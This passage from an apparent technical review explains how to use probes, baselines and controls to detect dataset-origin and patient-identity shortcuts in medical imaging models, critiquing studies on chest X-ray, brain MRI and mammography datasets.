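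For the patient head, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. A head that can identify only the dataset has to guess among 1,000 patients, which gives 0.1%. In general, if a cue sorts N patients into G groups and each patient has the same number of test images, a head that uses only that cue is right G/N of the time.

| What the head can read | Dataset head | Patient head |
|---|---|---|
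| Nothing | 33.3% | 1/3,000 = 0.033% |
| Diagnosis | 60% | 2/3,000 = 0.067% |
| Dataset | 100% | 3/3,000 = 0.1% |
| Dataset and diagnosis | 100% | 6/3,000 = 0.2% |

With one test image per patient, random guessing gets one image right on average. If there are six combinations of dataset and diagnosis, a patient head that detects only dataset and diagnosis gets six right on average. A paper could truthfully report this as six times chance, even though the head can't distinguish between patients with the same dataset and diagnosis.

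### Scoring within each diagnosis and dataset

When datasets differ in size, the usual correction is to report balanced accuracy, which is the head's accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. If dataset A had 10,000 images and datasets B and C had 1,000 each, a head that always predicted A would have an accuracy of 83.3% but a balanced accuracy of 33.3%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't correct for the diagnosis. In the constructed example, the label-only head correctly classifies 90% of the images from A, none from B and 90% from C, so its balanced accuracy is still 60%. Scoring within each diagnosis isn't enough by itself either, because answering "A" for every healthy image would be right 60% of the time.

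With both corrections, the label-only head has a balanced accuracy of 33.3% within each diagnosis. Among healthy images it always answers "A", so it classifies all of A correctly and none of B or C. Among images with the disease it always answers "C", so it classifies only C correctly. Any balanced accuracy above 33.3% within a diagnosis must then come from something other than the diagnosis label, or from chance. It could still come from the disease, because a dataset head could detect its severity, which may have differed between the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied.

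This correction needs enough patients in the rarest group. Only 100 patients in C are healthy, so a test set of 500 patients would contain about 17 of them. Classifying one more of these correctly raises the balanced accuracy among healthy patients by about two percentage points. It is better to use cross-validation, so that every patient is tested, and pool the predictions.

The developer has to report the patient head's accuracy separately for each dataset and limit the possible answers to patients in that dataset. A head that can identify only the dataset then performs at chance, which is 0.1%. Limiting the answers further to patients with the same diagnosis gives a chance level of 1% for the 100 sick patients in A and 0.11% for the 900 healthy ones. A head could still recognise a patient by the shape of a tumour, which reflects both identity and pathology.

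Some papers rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect becomes 1. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a study of brain MRI encoders, uses this formula for a target with K categories:

d = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

A balanced accuracy of 70% on three datasets gives a score of 0.55, or 0.25 if the label-only baseline of 0.6 replaces 1/K. The max in the formula turns every score below chance into 0. This hides the below-chance scores that can reveal a negative loss weight, and it pushes the average of repeated runs above 0 even when the features contain no information about the patient or dataset.

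Another option is to remove the effect of the diagnosis from the features before fitting the probe. Rahbar did this for age, sex and diagnosis together, and in the deep layers the site probe kept between 95% and 99.8% of its score. Differences between sites in these three variables therefore explain little of the probe's score in those layers. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, might explain more.

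### Shuffled labels

A baseline tells the developer what score to beat. The controls below test other explanations for a score.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | An error in the code, or a small test set, produced the score. |
| One random label per patient | The probe recognised patients and memorised their labels. |
| Untrained trunk, or raw image | The information was easy to read before any training. |
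| Model trained directly on the source | The images contain little source information to begin with. |
| Several seeds and splits | The result is luck. |
| File headers only | Something other than the image content gives away the diagnosis. |
| Planted cue | The head would have missed a cue even if one were there. |

The simplest control is to shuffle the source labels and fit the probe again. The score should then fall to chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* did this for the dataset probes that had reached an AUC of 1.000, and their average AUC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. The AUC stayed at 1.000 with real labels and equal numbers of recordings from each dataset, so differences in dataset size didn't explain the result.

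Free shuffling also breaks the link between source and diagnosis, so it can't show how much of the score comes from the diagnosis, but restricted shuffling can. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* shuffled the target values only among people from the same site, or only among people of the same gender. This breaks the link between the scan and the target but preserves the link between the target and the site or gender.

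A developer can apply the same idea to a dataset probe by shuffling the source labels among patients with the same diagnosis. The resulting score is a more realistic baseline than 60% because it accounts for how accurately the probe predicts the diagnosis. If the probe classifies patients as healthy or sick with only 80% accuracy, it will label 74% of the images from A as "A" and 74% of those from C as "C". Its best score on the shuffled labels is then about 49%. A dataset score of 58% would be well above this baseline, although it is below 60%.

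### Control tasks

A probe with many weights can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the features of a language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

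A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the real-task score by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't help. A non-linear patient or dataset probe should therefore probably have a small hidden layer.

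In a medical dataset, the control run assigns random labels to patients instead of words. In the constructed example, the developer gives each patient one of three labels at random and uses it for all four of that patient's images. Under an image-level split, a dataset probe can predict these labels only by recognising patients, so its score on them shows how much of its score on the real labels could come from recognition. Under a patient-disjoint split, the score on the random labels should fall to the chance level of 33.3%, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the split.

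Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses between patients, keeping the same label for all of a person's records, and then trained and tested the classifier under a record-wise split. The classifier can't learn the disease from such labels, so an average AUC above 0.5 shows that it recognises people. For voice recordings of 22 people with and without Parkinson's disease, the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of this distribution, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. For recordings of finger tapping, the AUC with the real diagnoses was in the upper tail, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease.

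*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used both a patient classifier and a control run with the diagnoses shuffled child by child. Under a record-wise split, the patient classifier identified the children from their movements with 100% accuracy. The control run then confirmed that recognizing individual children had inflated the diagnostic score.

Researchers disagree about what a control task measures. Hewitt and Liang designed it to measure the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is nearly trivial, because a lookup table with no learned weights can solve most of it by returning the tag each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the features came from a randomly initialised language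 model, so the score depends on the features as well as the probe.

That is a problem when comparing probes, but less so in a medical check, which measures how well the features identify patients. It does make a low score ambiguous, because the features may contain little about identity or the probe may be too weak to read it.

### Untrained trunks and directly trained models

A high probe score doesn't show that training put the information into the features. To test whether it did, the developer can fit the same probe to the raw image and to a copy of the trunk with its random starting weights.

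Rahbar tested an untrained encoder and a probe with no encoder on brain scans from six sites. Scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. On 546 scans, a linear probe on the encoder's last layer predicted the site with a score of 0.948 when the encoder was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.926 when it was pretrained on CT scans, and 0.956 when it was an untrained copy. Rahbar then shrank 331 of the scans to 12 × 12 × 12 values each and applied the probe directly to those values, and it still scored 0.95. The same shrunken scans predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 and contained almost no information about age.

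These controls showed that the scanning site was already detectable in the scans and that the encoders merely preserved it. Without them, Rahbar notes, the study would have appeared to show that pretrained encoders learn the site. Cleaner training data won't remove the site information, because even random layers preserve it. The clinical head can still use this information, whether it comes from training or from the scan.

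Random layers preserve some kinds of information better than others. Rahbar also tested measurements of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The raw measurements predicted the site with a score of 0.81 and explained about half of the variation in age. After five random layers, the site score was 0.36 and the measurements no longer predicted age. The baseline from an untrained trunk therefore depends on the kind of information, and a developer has to measure it for the network and data in question.

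The same control is useful for the clinical head, because a clinical score from pretrained features is weak evidence that the network learned about disease if random features score as well. *A Negative-Control Protocol* tested an EEG encoder called REVE on a Korean dataset of healthy people and people with cognitive impairment or dementia. The pretrained version had an AUC of 0.570, and a randomly initialised one had 0.667. In seizure detection, pretraining helped, with 0.793 against 0.691.

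To get an upper reference, the developer can train a whole network only to predict the source. If a dataset probe on the clinical trunk scores 70%, the label-only baseline is 60% and the directly trained network reaches 95%, the probe recovers 10 of the 35 points available above the baseline. If the directly trained network also reaches only 70%, the probe recovers about as much source information from the clinical trunk as direct training extracts from the images. Brown and colleagues use a directly trained model as one of the error bounds in their shortcut test, and Daouk and colleagues trained one for the kidney stains.

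### Several seeds and splits

An apparent effect in a single run may not be real. Rahbar made 30 comparisons between pretrained and untrained encoders, covering age, sex and diagnosis at five depths. On one split, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. The largest gap was for diagnosis, where the pretrained encoder scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and pretraining was still ahead by at least 0.05 in only one comparison.

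The random starting weights also affect the scores. For one type of untrained network, three seeds gave site scores of 0.932, 0.942 and 0.875. The developer should vary the split, the probe's seed and, if there is enough compute to retrain it, the trunk's seed. Repeating only the probe on one trunk can't show whether another training run would have produced different features.

Images of the same patient are not independent, so counting them separately can also make one run look more precise than it is. For a dataset probe that gets 60% right on 500 patients with four images each, treating the 2,000 images as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. If the probe always gives the same answer for all images of one patient, the test contains only 500 independent results and the standard error is 2.2 points. Resampling whole patients gives the right figure whether or not the probe's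 answers vary within a patient.

### Predicting the diagnosis from file headers

Some shortcuts can be found without a neural network. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (*Label leakage through file headers*, 2026) tested whether information with no diagnostic content could predict the diagnosis in six public mammography datasets. Their geometry control receives only the width, height, number of pixels and aspect ratio of each image. A second control receives four measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, after all images are resized to the same dimensions. Other controls receive a single identifier, and all the controls use the same standard classifier with default settings.

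The researchers decided in advance to stop and investigate a dataset if a control reached an AUC above 0.60. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two are inventors on a pending patent application for checking input data. They released their code and tables.

| Dataset | Input to the classifier | AUC for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | image dimensions | 0.979 |
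| KAU-BCMD, resized to 224 × 224 | texture | 0.847 |
| CMMD | image dimensions | 0.500 |
| CMMD | texture | 0.628 |
| CMMD | sub-collection | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | texture | 0.581 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | serial number of the patient | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | image dimensions | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | image dimensions | 0.573 |
| M-SYNTH (simulated) | texture and similar features | 0.507 |
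| INbreast | image dimensions | 0.486 |

In KAU-BCMD, no suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one, probably because the two groups had gone through different export or cropping steps. Most networks resize their inputs to a common size, but the images still differ in texture, and a network could learn that difference as a shortcut.

All CMMD images have the same dimensions, so the geometry control could only score 0.5. The problem with CMMD is that its two parts have different cancer rates, with 50.9% of breasts affected in the first and 98.4% in the second. The AUC of 0.775 follows from these proportions by the same arithmetic as the 0.86 in the constructed example. A dataset head with one label for all of CMMD would miss this difference, so sub-collections are worth labelling separately.

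Toufah and colleagues restricted CMMD to its first part, and the restricted dataset passed both planned controls. They later added the serial number in the patient identifier as a control, and it predicted cancer almost perfectly because the list contains long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. A network that sees only the image can't read the serial number, but it might detect something that varied with it, such as scanner settings that changed over time. Toufah and colleagues did not test this possibility. A probe that predicts the serial number from the trunk's features would test it directly.

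The result for CBIS-DDSM is less certain. The AUC of 0.654 is an average over 20 splits, and the researchers chose to judge the dataset by that average after seeing the results. On the official splits of its two parts, the AUCs were 0.588 and 0.563, both below the limit. Image size might also reflect breast size in this dataset, because the images are digitised film cropped to the breast. Each part has its own official training and test sets, and the study found that merging the two parts puts 31 patients in both the training and the test set.

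These controls take minutes and require no trained model. They test whether a non-diagnostic cue predicts the diagnosis, whereas the two heads test whether the trunk's features contain such a cue. Toufah and colleagues didn't measure how much any of these cues would raise a network's score. They also stress that a pass means only that these particular controls found nothing.

### Detectors certified on planted shortcuts

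A low score from a head could mean that there is no cue, or that the head can't detect one that is there. One way to tell which is to plant a known cue and check whether the head detects it.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for contrast and sharpness, two cues that vary with the X-ray machine and its software. They randomly labelled half of 46,894 normal chest X-rays positive, then changed the contrast of that half, or its sharpness in a second experiment. None of the images showed disease, so a network trained to separate the two halves could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.

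Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. On the original images, it should fail to separate positives from negatives, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. With the cue planted in the positive images, the AUC should be close to 1, and it was 1.00 for all five network designs. With the cue planted in the negative images instead, the AUC was 0.00, which is also perfect separation but with the ranking reversed.

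The researchers then ran the certified detectors on other collections. On COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from several sources, the sharpness detector separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the detectors' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and between 0.57 and 0.61 on those three collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. The COVIDx classifier's drop is consistent with the detectors' results, although other shortcuts in COVIDx may have contributed to it.

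The first exam is valid only if the Henry Ford images contain no contrast or sharpness shortcut. As evidence that they don't, the researchers cite the stable scores of the classifier trained on those images. A detector also finds only the cue it was trained on, so a collection can pass and still contain a different shortcut. One of the three collections that passed came from the region of Valencia, where DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positives and negatives.

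The same method can test a dataset head. The developer adds a faint mark or a slight blur to the images from one source, runs them through the frozen trunk and fits the probe again. If the score doesn't rise even for a cue that is easy to see, a low score on the original images doesn't show that the features lack source information. If the original score is already near 100%, it can't rise much, so the test is uninformative.

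### What ShortKit-ML combines

A probe is one of many ways to look for unwanted information in features. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, collected more than 20 detection methods and six methods for reducing shortcuts in one Python package. The detection methods include linear and non-linear probes, clustering, statistical tests on single features and comparisons of error rates between groups. The user supplies the feature vectors E, the diagnosis Y and an attribute A, such as sex or hospital. The package looks for cases where

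I(E; A | Y) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the features carry no information about the attribute once the diagnosis is known. Scoring a dataset head within each diagnosis is a simple way to check for such information, and conditional erasure is meant to remove it.

The package counts how many methods raise a flag, on the theory that agreement between different methods is more reliable than any single method. Cajas and colleagues tested 13 methods that need only the feature vectors. On features from CheXpert, a public chest X-ray dataset, six to eight of them flagged sex, depending on the encoder.

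These counts are weaker than they look, because three of the methods raised a flag every time the researchers ran them on synthetic features that contained no shortcut. Without those three, the count for sex falls to between three and five out of ten. Of the 12 methods used in the synthetic tests, four others never raised a flag, even for strong shortcuts. The results of the remaining five depended on whether a shortcut was there.

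False alarms also depend on the number of features. One of those five methods always raised a false alarm with 256 or more features, and another did with 512. A rule that required at least seven flags out of 12 still produced no false alarms, but the synthetic tests stopped at 512 features, fewer than the 768 produced by RAD-DINO, one of the chest X-ray encoders in the study.

For each encoder, the methods that flagged age were exactly those that flagged race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the fixed thresholds that turn each result into a yes or no. The probe never flagged race, although several other methods did. They take this as a sign that the features encode race in a form the probe can't detect. Some of those other methods flag everything, so this evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw counts. Anyone using the package to look for hospital information would do well to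 run it on shuffled hospital labels first and ignore any method that still flags them.

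## What dataset heads recover from medical models

Researchers have known since at least 2018 that a neural network can tell which hospital took a chest X-ray. Zech and colleagues found that their pneumonia network scored much better on pooled data than on data from either hospital alone. They also trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was almost always right. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network given brain MRI scans named the right site 85% of the time. The dataset had 1,880 scans from 41 sites and was originally assembled to study Parkinson's disease.

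In both cases the researchers trained the whole network to identify the source, so the results show how much information about the source the images contain. A probe on a trunk trained for another purpose shows how much of that information remains in the trunk's features. A result of 99% therefore means different things in the two designs.

### Networks trained to name the source

Guessing among 41 equally large sites would be right 2.4% of the time. The label-only baseline is somewhat higher if the share of scans from people with Parkinson's disease, 46% overall, varies between sites. But a head given only a yes-or-no diagnosis can predict at most two different sites, so it misclassifies every scan from the others. With K sites of equal size, its accuracy is at most 2/K, or 4.9% for 41 sites. If the sites differ in size, the limit is the combined share of scans from the two largest. The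 diagnosis alone could therefore explain an accuracy of 85% only if two of the 41 sites had supplied at least 85% of the scans.

This limit is much less reassuring with few sources. It is 50% for four datasets and 66.7% for three, and the label-only baseline of 60% in the constructed example is close to it.

Souza and colleagues also used logistic regression to study which recorded variables contributed to the network's decisions. Disease status and scanner type were both significant confounders, so the site labels partly reflect the equipment and partly reflect the people scanned.

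In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study with several clinical centres, and it identified the centre with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between the centres. A network that predicts outcomes could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the centre, although this experiment doesn't show that any network does so.

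Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran a much larger test, using 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public datasets: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They used a patient-disjoint split and measured how well networks identified each image's dataset by F1, which combines the share of images assigned to a dataset that belong to it with the share of the dataset's images that the network finds. Random guessing among four equally large datasets gives an F1 of about 25%. A ResNet50, a common image network, reached 99.28%, and the weakest of their three networks, a vision transformer, reached 95.43%.

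The researchers got these scores after trying to make the images alike. They stored all the images as JPG files with the same compression factor, resized them to the same dimensions and rescaled each one's brightness. They then cropped each image to the lungs and covered its top corners, where markers usually appear, with black squares.

Dack and Dai don't report a label-only baseline. The four datasets have overlapping lists of findings, so the findings alone don't identify the dataset, but some are probably more common in one dataset than in another. The 2/K limit doesn't apply, because an X-ray can show many combinations of findings. A baseline high enough to explain the 99% score seems very unlikely. A baseline would be more useful for interpreting the lower scores that Dack and Dai got from heavily altered images.

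The dataset labels also combine several differences. The ResNet50 identified PadChest more reliably than the other three datasets in every version of the images. PadChest is the only one from outside the United States. It is also the only one that the makers of a software library had converted from the original medical files before Dack and Dai obtained it. The Spanish patients, the Spanish equipment or the conversion could each explain why PadChest was easier to recognise.

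### Probes on trunks trained for another purpose

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical head and a dataset head on the same frozen trunk, Mammo-CLIP, an encoder pretrained on mammograms. They did not adapt the trunk to any of the study's datasets, and they used a patient-disjoint split. The dataset head's classes were NLBSD, from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, and CBIS-DDSM and CMMD, two of the datasets that Toufah and colleagues tested.

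The dataset head identified the three sources with accuracies of 99.7%, 98.8% and 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. The appropriate baseline is the score a head could get just by separating normal from abnormal exams, which is higher than the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Only 1.29% of the NLBSD exams were suspicious, while the other two datasets contain no normal screening exams. A head that answered "NLBSD" for every normal exam and "CMMD" for every abnormal one would be right about 98.7% of NLBSD, all of CMMD and none of CBIS-DDSM. Its balanced accuracy would be 66.2%, close to the 66.7% maximum for a head that gives only two answers for three sources.

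The probe clearly beat this baseline. It also separated CBIS-DDSM from CMMD almost perfectly, which it could not have done using only whether an exam was normal. But CBIS-DDSM is scanned film and CMMD is digital, so the two were probably easy to tell apart.

Scoring the probe on abnormal exams alone would lower the baseline to 33.3%, though NLBSD has only 149 suspicious exams. Balancing the data in advance is better where possible, as the researchers did for a benchmark of 20 pathology models described by BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin.

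The mammography study also offers a hint about whether the clinical head, which took the same features as input, used the source. Trained on NLBSD alone, the head had an AUC of 0.737 on the NLBSD test set. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues then added abnormal images from the other datasets to the training data, while all the normal images still came from NLBSD. The AUC on the same test set fell to 0.644 with CMMD, 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images the model detected fell from 66% to 53–55%.

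They argue that the added images pushed the classifier towards detecting an image's source instead of disease. This is plausible because every added image was abnormal, which made the source an excellent predictor of the label. But another of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also tested the classifier trained with CMMD images on a set whose abnormal images came from both NLBSD and CMMD and whose normal images came only from NLBSD. A classifier that detected the source would score nearly every CMMD image above nearly every normal one. Even if CMMD had supplied only half of the abnormal test images, the AUC would be about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.644, or 0.82, but it was 0.653.

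The clinical head therefore seems to have made little use of a cue that another linear head could recover almost perfectly from the same features. AUC may have fallen simply because the clinical head was trained on fewer of the subtle findings it had to detect in the NLBSD test set. Each training batch contained 20 abnormal images, and once the two datasets were mixed, most of these probably came from CMMD, which has far more abnormal images than NLBSD. Retraining with a fixed number of abnormal NLBSD images per batch would test this explanation.

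Bouaziz and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen image encoders of vision-language models, which learn to match medical images with written reports. They used two stand-ins for an image's source, a broad grouping of directories and the particular folder, both taken from how the OpenI files are organised. The probes could recover both from the image features, with no patient or study in both the training and test sets.

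The paper adds that high accuracy on such a probe "does not by itself establish hospital-site leakage". A folder might correspond to a hospital, but it might also contain images uploaded at the same time, or mostly images taken from the side, and the probe would score well in any of these cases. The text also doesn't give the number of folders or the share of images in the largest one, so the accuracies in the paper's chart are difficult to interpret.

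The features were much less useful for the task the models had learned. Bouaziz and colleagues trained models on PadChest, then used them to search 6,800 OpenI entries for each image's report. The right entry was among the top ten for about 0.2% of the images, compared with 0.15% by chance. This test is too strict, because several entries can share the same report. Still, features can contain information about which dataset an image came from without being much help at a new hospital.

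### Where the signal comes from

A near-perfect score doesn't show which cue the head relied on. One way to find out is to alter the images, retrain the network and see how much its score drops. Dack and Dai did this with the ResNet50 on two versions of the X-rays. For one they used the lung region described above, and for the other they blacked out everything except the lungs, heart and nearby large vessels.

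| Change to the images | F1, lung region | F1, lungs and heart only |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 99.28% | 98.96% |
| Random changes to brightness and texture | 98.30% | 97.27% |
| MixUp (blending pairs of images) | 97.62% | 98.21% |
| Augmentations combined | 95.96% | 95.06% |
| Patches shuffled | 97.81% | 96.13% |
| Pixels shuffled | 62.52% | 57.81% |

Shuffling patches lowered the score for the lung region by only 1.5 points, because it breaks up the anatomy but preserves the texture inside each patch. Shuffling single pixels destroys the texture too, and the score fell by 37 points. Much of the source information must therefore lie in how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. These relationships could come from the detector, from software that sharpens the image or reduces noise, or from how someone resized and saved it.

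Shuffling the pixels of each image in a new random order preserves only the number of pixels at each brightness. The network still reached 62.52% accuracy, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Dack and Dai had already given every image the same average brightness and spread, so the network must have used other features of the brightness distribution. In the second version of the images, shuffling also preserves the number of blacked-out pixels, and that number reveals how much of the picture the organs fill.

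Very fine detail is not essential for identifying the dataset. When Dack and Dai shrank the lung images, the score was 97.35% at 64 × 64 pixels and 93.67% at 32 × 32, which is only 2% as many pixels as in the 224 × 224 images they normally used. Shrinking an image averages away a lot of detector noise, so some of the signal must be coarser than that noise.

**Anatomy and framing.** Dack and Dai also replaced each X-ray with a segmentation network's map of 14 anatomical structures. These maps contain no brightness or texture from the original image, but the ResNet50 still reached 86.59%. It reached 88.62% when they reduced the maps to outlines one pixel wide. The vision transformer reached only 68.37% on the maps and 61.31% on the outlines, so its scores alone would have been misleading.

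The conclusion that pixel intensity and texture are the main source of the bias is reasonable. However, the further conclusion that structure is largely irrelevant is too strong, because a network can recognise the dataset from outlines nearly nine times out of ten.

Their measurements suggest what the network could have used to identify the dataset. The left lung filled 16.8% of the average PadChest image and 12.2% of the average CheXpert image, while the background filled 30% and 40%, respectively. These differences may reflect the patients' bodies, how deeply they breathed in or how tightly the technician framed the picture. They could also arise if the segmentation network makes different mistakes on different datasets. No single measurement is enough to identify the dataset, because images from the same dataset vary a lot. If the left lung's share of the image followed a normal distribution,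 using it alone to distinguish PadChest from CheXpert would be right only about 70% of the time.

Brain scans show a similar pattern. Souza and colleagues tested deformation maps, which record how much each part of a brain must stretch or shrink to match a standard brain. Their network identified the site with 54% accuracy from these maps and 85% from the ordinary scans. So brain shape also carries site information, either because the sites studied different people or because their scanners distort shapes slightly differently.

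**Markers.** The network still scored 99.28% when squares covered the corners of the chest X-rays, and 99.25% and 99.15% with squares of two other sizes. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues removed all markers and background from the mammograms, and their probe was still almost perfect. Markers can still matter, since DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping them could change a COVID-19 prediction dramatically. When an image contains several cues that are each enough to identify the dataset, removing one barely affects the score, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how informative that cue was.

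To find out what can be predicted from the markers, a developer can crop them out of the images and train a head on the crops alone. The same approach works for the background or image size, which Toufah and colleagues tested separately from the image content.

**Compression and processing.** Image files in the same format can still have different processing histories. Dack and Dai converted the NIH and PadChest images from PNG, which is lossless, to JPG, the format of the other two datasets. An image that was compressed as a JPG before it was resized may keep traces that a newly converted one lacks. Dack and Dai didn't test the images without equalizing compression, so their result shows that this step was insufficient but not whether it helped.

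In the more extensive mammography pipeline, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues applied the brightness display settings stored in each file, rescaled every image to the same brightness range, cropped it to the breast and flipped images of right breasts to face left. They suggest that film grain, traces of digitisation and differences in manufacturers' settings remained after this processing. Differences in age and breast density between the three populations may also have remained, and the experiment does not separate their effects from those of the imaging process.

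Souza and colleagues trained one network on ordinary brain scans and another on brain scans whose intensities they had harmonised across sites. Both identified the site with 85% accuracy. Harmonisation may have removed one difference in brightness but left others that were just as useful for identifying the site.

In these studies, the image transformations that substantially lowered the dataset classification score also destroyed most of the picture. Nobody could diagnose pneumonia from shuffled pixels, and an outline of the lungs doesn't show what is inside them. Bouaziz and colleagues found a milder trade-off when they altered features inside the network. Instance normalisation, which rescales each image's features separately, reduced the accuracy of their source probes more than any other method they tried, but it also harmed clinical performance the most.

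**Differences between patients.** A high dataset score can come from the equipment or from the patients, and how a developer should respond depends on which. Better preprocessing can reduce differences in file handling, but one hospital's patients will still be older than another's. Encoding age may also be useful to a model if age affects how a disease looks.

Matching patients on age, sex and diagnosis before fitting the head partly separates site effects from differences between patients, as does Rahbar's method of removing these variables from the features. Scanning the same people at several sites would be a stronger test, because differences between patients could not explain a head's ability to identify the site.

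### How merging datasets can hide the problem

When a model does badly at other hospitals, adding data from those hospitals to the training set usually improves the test score. But the test images now come from the same sources as the training images, so a model that has learned a separate rule for each source will appear to work everywhere.

Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) illustrate this risk in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*. They collected ten mammography datasets, seven of which have labels for healthy, benign and malignant, and trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of five pretrained encoders. They split the data by patient. With Mammo-CLIP, classifiers trained on one dataset had an average F1 of 0.73 on new patients from the same dataset and 0.32 on other datasets. A classifier trained on the merged data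 averaged 0.65 across the datasets.

The 0.32 figure measures performance on unfamiliar datasets, while the 0.65 figure is for datasets that supplied training images, so comparing them can't establish that merging nearly solved the problem. The merged classifier may have learned general signs of cancer or learned to handle each dataset in its own way.

A classifier could often give the right diagnosis in these datasets by recognising which one an image came from. In the researchers' own Lebanese dataset, 1,993 of 3,090 images are benign and only two are malignant. In CMMD, 1,640 of 2,742 images are malignant and none are healthy. In the Iraqi dataset, 620 of 745 images are healthy and none are benign. A classifier that always gave the most common diagnosis for the dataset it recognised would be right 64%, 60% and 83% of the time, without having learned anything about breast tissue. Scoring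 each dataset separately exposes the inflated pooled AUC in the constructed example, but it doesn't expose this shortcut, because there are three diagnoses here and knowing the source helps to rule one out.

Germani and colleagues conclude that merging improves overall performance without fully removing bias, but they do not themselves claim that it hides shortcuts. They point to large differences that remained between datasets and between patient groups, particularly at the extremes of age and breast density.

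They also did not report a dataset head's score. Their evidence about the source comes from t-SNE, which arranges feature vectors on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. The Mammo-CLIP features formed tight clusters by dataset, and they suggest that classifiers overfitted to these characteristics and therefore failed elsewhere. But the features of another encoder, GLORIA, showed no clear clusters, and its classifiers fell just as far, from 0.68 to 0.28. A linear head might have identified the source from GLORIA's features too, since a flat map can hide differences that the head would detect among hundreds of features.

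The drop could also come from the different mix of diagnoses in each dataset. CMMD contains no healthy breasts, so a classifier trained only on it will fail on a dataset full of them, whether or not it can identify the source. Breast density allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because most of the datasets with density labels include all four grades. For density, the average F1 with Mammo-CLIP fell only from 0.53 to 0.42.

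To test a merged model properly, the developer has to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. If the model reaches 0.65 on the datasets it trained on but falls towards 0.32 on each one left out, merging has mostly taught it the characteristics of more sources. If it stays near 0.65 on the datasets left out, the larger training set has helped it generalise. A dataset probe is useful alongside this test, but it could score close to 100% in either case.

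## What patient heads recover, and how patient overlap inflates clinical scores

Medical images and recordings contain a lot of information about who the patient is, so telling thousands of patients apart is easier than it sounds. If the same patients appear in the training and test data, a network can use that information to diagnose them correctly.

### How recognisable patients are

In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) believed they were the first to show that a network can recover a patient's identity from chest X-rays. They used the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their Siamese network scores how likely two X-rays are to show the same person. The training, validation and test sets had no patients in common, so the network was tested on people whose X-rays were not in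 its training data.

The network reached an AUC of 0.9940 and an accuracy of 95.55% on 100,000 test pairs, half of which were same-patient pairs. It wrongly matched 1.8% of the different-patient pairs and missed 7.1% of the same-patient pairs.

The network could usually recognise a patient even when the two X-rays were taken years apart. An earlier version, with an AUC of 0.9896, recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. A new disease in the second image made almost no difference. Clips and other foreign material didn't explain the result, since the AUC was 0.997 both on a small set of images with such objects and on a set without them. Heatmaps of the network's decisions mainly highlighted the shape of the lungs and ribs.

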